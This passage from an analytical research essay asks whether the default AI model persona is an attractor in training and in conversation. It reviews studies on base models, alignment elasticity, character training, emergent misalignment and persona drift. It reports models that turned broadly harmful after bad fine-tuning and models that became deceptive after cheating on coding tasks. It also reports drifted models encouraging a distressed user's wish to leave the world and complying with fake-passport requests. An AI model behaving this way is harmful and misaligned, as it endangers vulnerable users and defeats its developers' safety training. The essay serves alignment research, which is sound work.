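With no correlation, three families count as three independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three count as 1.5 and 25 similar families count as only 1.9. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. Nobody has measured ρ for model families, and 0.5 is only an illustration, but shared web text and shared recipes make zero very unlikely. Levine and colleagues describe all modern models as close relatives, since each has learned from the web either directly or through the output of other models.

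How much the shared sources matter depends on the claim. If the claim is that models trained on human writing learn to distinguish consultants from ghosts, the common text is part of the explanation, and three separately built models are a reasonable check that the result doesn't depend on one company's engineering. The three families provide little more evidence than one for the claim that the job of assisting strangers would always lead to this character, because common text, training recipes and answers copied from other models could also explain the likeness.

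For that second claim, one assistant with a separate history would be more useful than many new models trained on the current web. Talkie comes closest, but it isn't fully separate because Claude was involved in its post-training. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own models trained on old text as the judges in future versions, which would remove most of the modern influence. They have also trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text. If both models went through the same post-training, comparing their persona spaces would show how much the modern web contributes, including text from chatbots.

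## Is the default assistant an attractor?

An attractor is a state that many starting points lead to and that a system returns to after a disturbance. For example, a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if you nudge it. People who write about default assistants use the word in two senses, and evidence for one gives little reason to believe the other.

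The default assistant could be an attractor in training, which changes a model's parameters, or in conversation, where the parameters stay fixed and only the text changes. It is an attractor of training if different base models and recipes end near the same character, and if models that further training has pushed away from that character tend to return to it. It is an attractor of conversation if a model that has taken on another character, or drifted from its usual one, returns to the assistant without being asked.

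### How little it takes to bring out an assistant

If the assistant is an attractor of training, weak and varied pushes should be enough to move a base model to it. Two studies of older models tested how weak the push could be.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a system prompt and three fixed example exchanges, with no further training, and tested them on 1,000 instructions. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the post-trained versions.

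"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. It took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most of the tokens that the base model ranked lower were stylistic, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", and the two models differed less as an answer went on.

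These figures understate the change. The base model ranked each token given the chat model's answer up to that point, so it was continuing text that already sounded like an assistant. The three examples also followed the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, a list of points and a closing summary with a safety note. A base model that produces this character after three examples is copying them, whereas it would produce the character without examples if the character were an attractor.

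Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, because some of their training data showed no assistant. They trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, in one experiment on 1,030 good answers with the questions deleted, and in others on one narrow kind of text, such as poems with their titles. A judge model then compared each trained model's replies to general instructions with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, where 50 would mean equal quality.

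| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers without questions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The models trained only on answers did nearly as well as those trained on both questions and answers. Base models can apparently already match answers to questions. Base Llama gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent after instruction tuning.

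The results from the narrow datasets are more surprising. When Hewitt and colleagues asked how the US states got their names, the models trained on poems, recipes or maths problems gave explanations. Their answers kept some formatting from the training data, such as a recipe's opening hyphen or the four hash marks that end each maths solution. Only the chess models failed, because they answered nearly everything with a chess game.

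Hewitt and colleagues used three handwritten rules to adjust a base model's token probabilities. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the answer, penalised repeated tokens, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With all three rules, base Llama won 24.4 per cent of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version. Removing any one rule reduced this to between 10.4 and 16.3 per cent.

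Several unrelated pushes therefore lead to the same behaviour, as they would with an attractor. But that behaviour is answering the question, and a win rate is weak evidence about which character is speaking. One of the rules sharply lowered the probability of "I", so the model may have answered impersonally, like a reference book.

Some developers were already adding instruction data to the pre-training of base models by 2024, which would make these results less surprising. OLMo's developers had not done so intentionally, and its results were similar. The practice has since become common, so we would learn less from the same experiment on a current base model.

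### Does further training bring the assistant back or remove it?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the state a model returns to is the base model. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. If you pull on the ends, the soft spring stretches more than the stiff one. In their analogy, a dataset's size is its stiffness, so when new training disturbs a model,

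size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pre-training text is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, further training should wear away the effects of post-training about 10,000 times as fast as those of pre-training. This estimate comes from a theorem about a model that learns all its datasets together. Real training goes through them one after another, so the numbers can only be a rough guide.

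In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during supervised fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later snapshots on earlier snapshots' answers, and earlier snapshots on later ones' answers. Training on the earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes negligible, with losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721 in the closest case and 0.2268 and 0.3229 in the widest. The earlier answers may be easier to predict, in which case the lower loss doesn't show that the model tends to return to its earlier behavior.

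In their other experiment, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but ended up less safe than the others. Their scores dropped quickly and then levelled off. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The early drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small open model TinyLlama that had more pre-training.

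Some of the drop must be ordinary learning, since the new examples were the opposite of the old ones. Also, safe answers and positive film reviews are not personas, and a base model has no default character to return to. Still, the results count against the idea that the default assistant is an attractor. A small number of opposing examples moved these models away from their post-trained behavior, and more post-training beforehand did not prevent this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions from early pre-training could still bring out evil in a post-trained model, which is compatible with these results.

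### One recipe, eleven characters

Developers can also train a model towards a different default on purpose. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this with eleven characters in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a remorseful, a loving and a malicious assistant. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as one about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics.

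A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of prompts while playing the character, and the small model answered the same prompts as the default assistant. Direct preference optimisation trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own, which pushed it directly away from the default assistant.

After that, each model wrote 10,000 texts about its own character, held 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained on the transcripts to fill in details that the ten statements left out. For example, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote in a biography of itself that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

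To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it. A judge guessed the trait from the reply, and the researchers used 25,000 such choices to rate about 150 traits, much as chess players are rated from their wins and losses. Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of only 0.44. Qwen preferred to be methodical and formal, and Llama was more often colloquial. Gemma was more excitable, enthusiastic and anxious, which fits the distress that Soligo and colleagues observed in a larger Gemma 3 model. After training on the loving character, the average correlation was 0.87.

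One shared recipe made three families much more alike than their developers' own recipes had. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so some of the 0.87 may reflect how that model interprets words like "gentle". Even so, the result favours the recipe over an attractor as the reason assistants agree on the finer points of character.

Maiya and colleagues also tried to make the models drop their characters. They added instructions such as ignoring role-play and answering in a way that felt true to the model's real identity, and a classifier guessed which of the eleven characters had written each reply. Characters set only by a system prompt often gave way to the generic helpful assistant. Steered characters held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the most robust on average, so a model asked to answer as its real identity can evidently still answer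 in a trained character, such as a sarcastic one.

The experiment is a limited test of whether the default assistant is an attractor, because it changed the assistant's temperament but not its role. All three models were already assistants when it began, and all eleven characters still are. The poetic character comes closest to a bard, but it still answers questions, and the malicious one sabotages people by giving them bad help. When a user asked Llama where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and casual versions all declined to say, each in its own manner.

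The models seemed able to use their knowledge without their usual manner. The loving version of Llama scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original scored 67.4, a difference within the margin of error. Only the malicious character, whose instructions encouraged misleading answers, did clearly worse on some tests. A stronger test of the attractor idea would start from a base model and use the same method to make a ghost or a hermit the default. If the resulting model kept turning into a helpful assistant, that would be good evidence that the assistant role is an attractor.

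### A harmful character that many kinds of training produce

Training can also lead to a character that no developer wants, as in emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 requests per dataset. Every dataset made the model broadly harmful, while correct answers to the same requests did not. When a user wanted quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

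Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is just a number and contains no description of a character, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents. In their written reasoning, some of the resulting models mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". But models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly malicious.

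Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations to find out what the harmful models had in common. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training, and steered with the thousand most likely candidates. Ten of these strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. One, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to ordinary GPT-4o made the model harmful, and subtracting it from the harmful models largely restored their normal behaviour.

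*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable pattern in four open models. Bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature in a well-behaved model could raise its rate of harmful answers to as much as 62 per cent. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The harmful character, like the consultants and ghosts, seems to come from human writing.

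Different datasets, training methods and models therefore lead to similar features, which meets half of the definition of an attractor. It doesn't meet the other half, because the harmful character is easy to remove. After a model was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, training it on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely, and harmless data unrelated to ethics also worked. These numbers may overstate the difference, since fewer than 6,000 examples might have been enough to cause the misalignment.

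Ji and colleagues' spring analogy suggests that GPT-4o may return to its usual assistant character because the bad answers were among the smallest sets of data it had learned from, and so should give way first whatever they contained. The other explanation is that the assistant is a deeper attractor than the malicious character. To separate the two, someone could train GPT-4o into a harmless oddity, such as constant sarcasm, and count how many unrelated examples it takes to bring back the usual assistant. If sarcasm wore off as quickly as malice, the small size of the training set would be the likelier explanation.

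### Drift during conversation

The best evidence on the conversational sense of "attractor" comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested whether models stay near the default assistant when no system prompt gives them a role. They call movement away from it persona drift. A frontier model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each subject had 100 conversations, from five invented users with 20 topics each. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one of them steered conversations in an unusual way.

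They projected the average activation of each reply onto the Assistant Axis. Gemma, Qwen and Llama drifted only slightly during coding and writing, staying within the assistant's usual range. All three moved well away from that range in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user.

Four kinds of message led to replies far from the assistant. Some pressed the model to reflect on its own processes, and others demanded that it describe its experience, such as what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. Emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular authorial voice had the same effect. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept the model near the assistant.

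Drift sometimes led to harmful replies. In one conversation, Qwen told a user with increasingly delusional ideas about AI that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. Activation capping, which keeps a model's position on the axis from falling below a set value, prevented both replies. Lu and colleagues chose these case studies as illustrations, so they don't show how often such replies occur.

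Models can leave the assistant persona without anyone telling them to play a role. They tend to stay in it during coding but can drift away in emotional conversations, which a strong attractor would have prevented. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant's region of persona space.

### A pull towards the assistant, or a response to the latest message?

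Drift alone doesn't tell us whether a displaced model tends to come back. A simple formula helps to separate the possibilities:

next distance from the assistant = k × current distance + push from the user's message

Suppose a model is 8 units from the default assistant and the user's next messages push it neither closer nor farther away. If k is 0.5, its distance falls to 4, then 2, then 1, as it would if the default assistant were pulling it back. If k is 1, it stays at 8. If k is 0, the position of each reply depends only on the latest message.

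Lu and colleagues' regressions fit a low k. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variance in its change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

The 10 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. If each message were unrelated to the one before it, and k were 0, the latest message would explain about 27 to 39 per cent of the change, half the share it explains of the position. It is half because the change also depends on the previous position, which the latest message would not help predict. Real messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the latest one also predicts the previous position, and the two predictions largely cancel out. We should therefore expect a low figure for the change when conversations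 stay on one subject, whether or not there is a pull.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model's earlier position does affect its later behavior. They gave models one of 275 roles and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role instruction was still in the text when the model wrote its second reply, and that could explain the result. Because a model carries only the transcript from one turn to the next, the effect of its earlier position is hard to separate from the effect of the words that produced it.

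The one case that looks like a return involved Qwen. In the first message, the user told it to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, which moved it far from the assistant. A question about its background, which required it to invent a life story, moved it further away. Enough ordinary requests, such as one about how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back into the assistant's range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had complied with every earlier request of this kind.

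Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor", but the simpler reading is that Qwen was responding to the messages. Practical questions produce assistant-like replies in all their conversations, so we would expect the same here even without an attractor. The transcript still mattered, because the models rarely gave harmful answers to the same kinds of question without a role. The refusal rate of one half suggests that the old instruction still had an effect, even though Qwen's position on the axis looked normal.

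In a small Gemma model, *Many Are My Names* identified four early-layer features that replace a persona with the assistant when researchers strengthen them. Three of the four still worked after the persona had given a reply, but only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message. This suggests that the model brings the assistant back while it reads a request.

Maiya and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test with a neutral message. An unmodified model answered a question in its usual helpful manner. A version trained on one of the eleven characters then saw this exchange and received the follow-up "Tell me more". Although this message is neutral, the reply before it favours the ordinary assistant. The table shows how well a classifier recognised the trained character in the second reply, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random guessing would score about 0.09.

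| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After the full recipe | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The models mostly returned to their trained character, and did so more reliably after more training. Models given only preference training more often continued as the ordinary assistant. A model may therefore be drawn back to whichever character its training made the default, which need not be the ordinary assistant.

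Nobody seems to have run the same test on ordinary assistants. Researchers could insert a first reply in the voice of a ghost, send the neutral message "Tell me more", and see whether Gemma, Qwen and Llama continue as the ghost. Repeating the message for several turns would give an estimate of k for each family.
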